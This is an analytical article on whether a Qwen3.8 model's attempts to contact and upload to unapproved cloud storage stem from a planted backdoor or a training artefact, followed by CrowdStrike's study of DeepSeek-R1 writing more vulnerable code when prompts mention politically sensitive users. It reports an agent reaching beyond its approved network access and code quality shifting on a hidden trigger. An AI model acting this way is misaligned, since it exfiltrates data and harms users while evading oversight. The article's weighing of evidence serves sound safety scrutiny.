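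An accidental origin would not make the behaviour safe, since the model tried to contact outside hosts that nobody had approved. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, told VentureBeat that the model's reasoning had given no sign of what it was about to do. Wes regards the backdoor as unproven but recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model until someone has investigated further. This is sensible, because restricting a model's permissions requires much weaker evidence than accusing its maker.

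Check Point and Zenity, which ran the follow-ups, also have a commercial interest, since both sell products for controlling AI agents. Either explanation helps sell those products, because an agent that accidentally contacts strange servers needs controlling as much as a malicious one does. Neither company had an obvious commercial reason to favour an artefact over a backdoor, which makes their results on that question somewhat more credible.

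### What Alibaba's records could settle

Outsiders have the weights, but whether the upload attempt came from a planted backdoor or a training artefact depends on how the model was trained. Alibaba could answer much of that question with records it probably has.

The most useful records would be the set-up files and logs of the environments in which Alibaba trained the Qwen3.8 models. If these contain many storage links with the same template and the same dates as the invented ones, memorisation would explain the download requests well. If they also contain recorded sessions in which an agent uploads a test string to check that storage works, those sessions would explain the upload too. Searching for a known template takes few resources even in a very large collection, and Alibaba could let an outside auditor do it without publishing the data.

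Running Forum AI's blocked-page test on each saved checkpoint could show when the upload attempts began. A gradual rise in their rate while the model trained in environments with Alibaba storage would point to an artefact. A sudden rise after a short, separate round of fine-tuning would be more suspicious, and an investigator would then want to see the examples used in that round.

Alibaba Cloud should also be able to tell whether the bucket in Cohere's trace ever existed and, if so, who rented it and when. A bucket that belonged to the Qwen training team and was closed after training would fit the artefact explanation, but one that an unknown customer opened shortly before the model's release would not. If the bucket never existed, the model presumably invented the name, as it invented many others in the replays.

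These records would be less convincing if Alibaba selected them after the accusation, since outsiders could not confirm that they were complete. Positive evidence would be easier to trust, because a large number of matching links in the training logs would explain the behaviour even if the archive were incomplete.

### Reports of insecure code for politically sensitive users

Security companies have also claimed that Chinese open-weight models write worse code for people the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike published the best-known study, on DeepSeek-R1, in November 2025. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the surrounding description and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts. In some versions, the code was for a group or place that is politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike ran the open weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not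 have affected the results.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 27.2% of cases when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt included no such description. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its code. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the behaviour. Under CrowdStrike's explanation, the behaviour would be a training artefact with a trigger.

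This design is better than a single trace because it compares the same tasks with and without the suspected cue. But the result is less striking than it looks, because splitting 30,250 prompts across 121 versions leaves about 250 answers for each. With that many versions, chance alone would be expected to put the highest result around six percentage points above the average. Retesting the Tibet wording on new tasks would be more convincing than the original figure.

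Hirundo has made a similar claim about Alibaba's programming model, Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo sells software that removes unwanted behaviour from trained models, so it benefits directly if customers believe that popular models contain such behaviour. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a similar but more general interest. These interests don't show that the findings are wrong, but they are good reasons to want an independent replication in which the people grading the code don't know which user it was written for.

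Even if both claims are correct, insecure code is not data exfiltration. A vulnerability causes harm only once the code is in use and an attacker finds the flaw, and code review or a security scanner may catch it first. The defences also differ, since restricting an agent's network access doesn't prevent flaws in the code it writes.
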